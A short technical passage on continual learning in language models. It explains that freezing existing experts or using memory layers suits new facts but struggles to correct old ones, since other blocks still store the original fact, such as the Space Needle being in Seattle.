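Another way to protect old knowledge, which He mentions, is to freeze the existing experts and add new ones for new data. This suits facts the model has never seen, but it is less suited to correcting a fact because the frozen experts still promote the old answer. The same problem arises with memory layers when they replace only one feed-forward block, as in He's models. The other blocks may also store the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and an edit to the memory slots would have to outweigh them.
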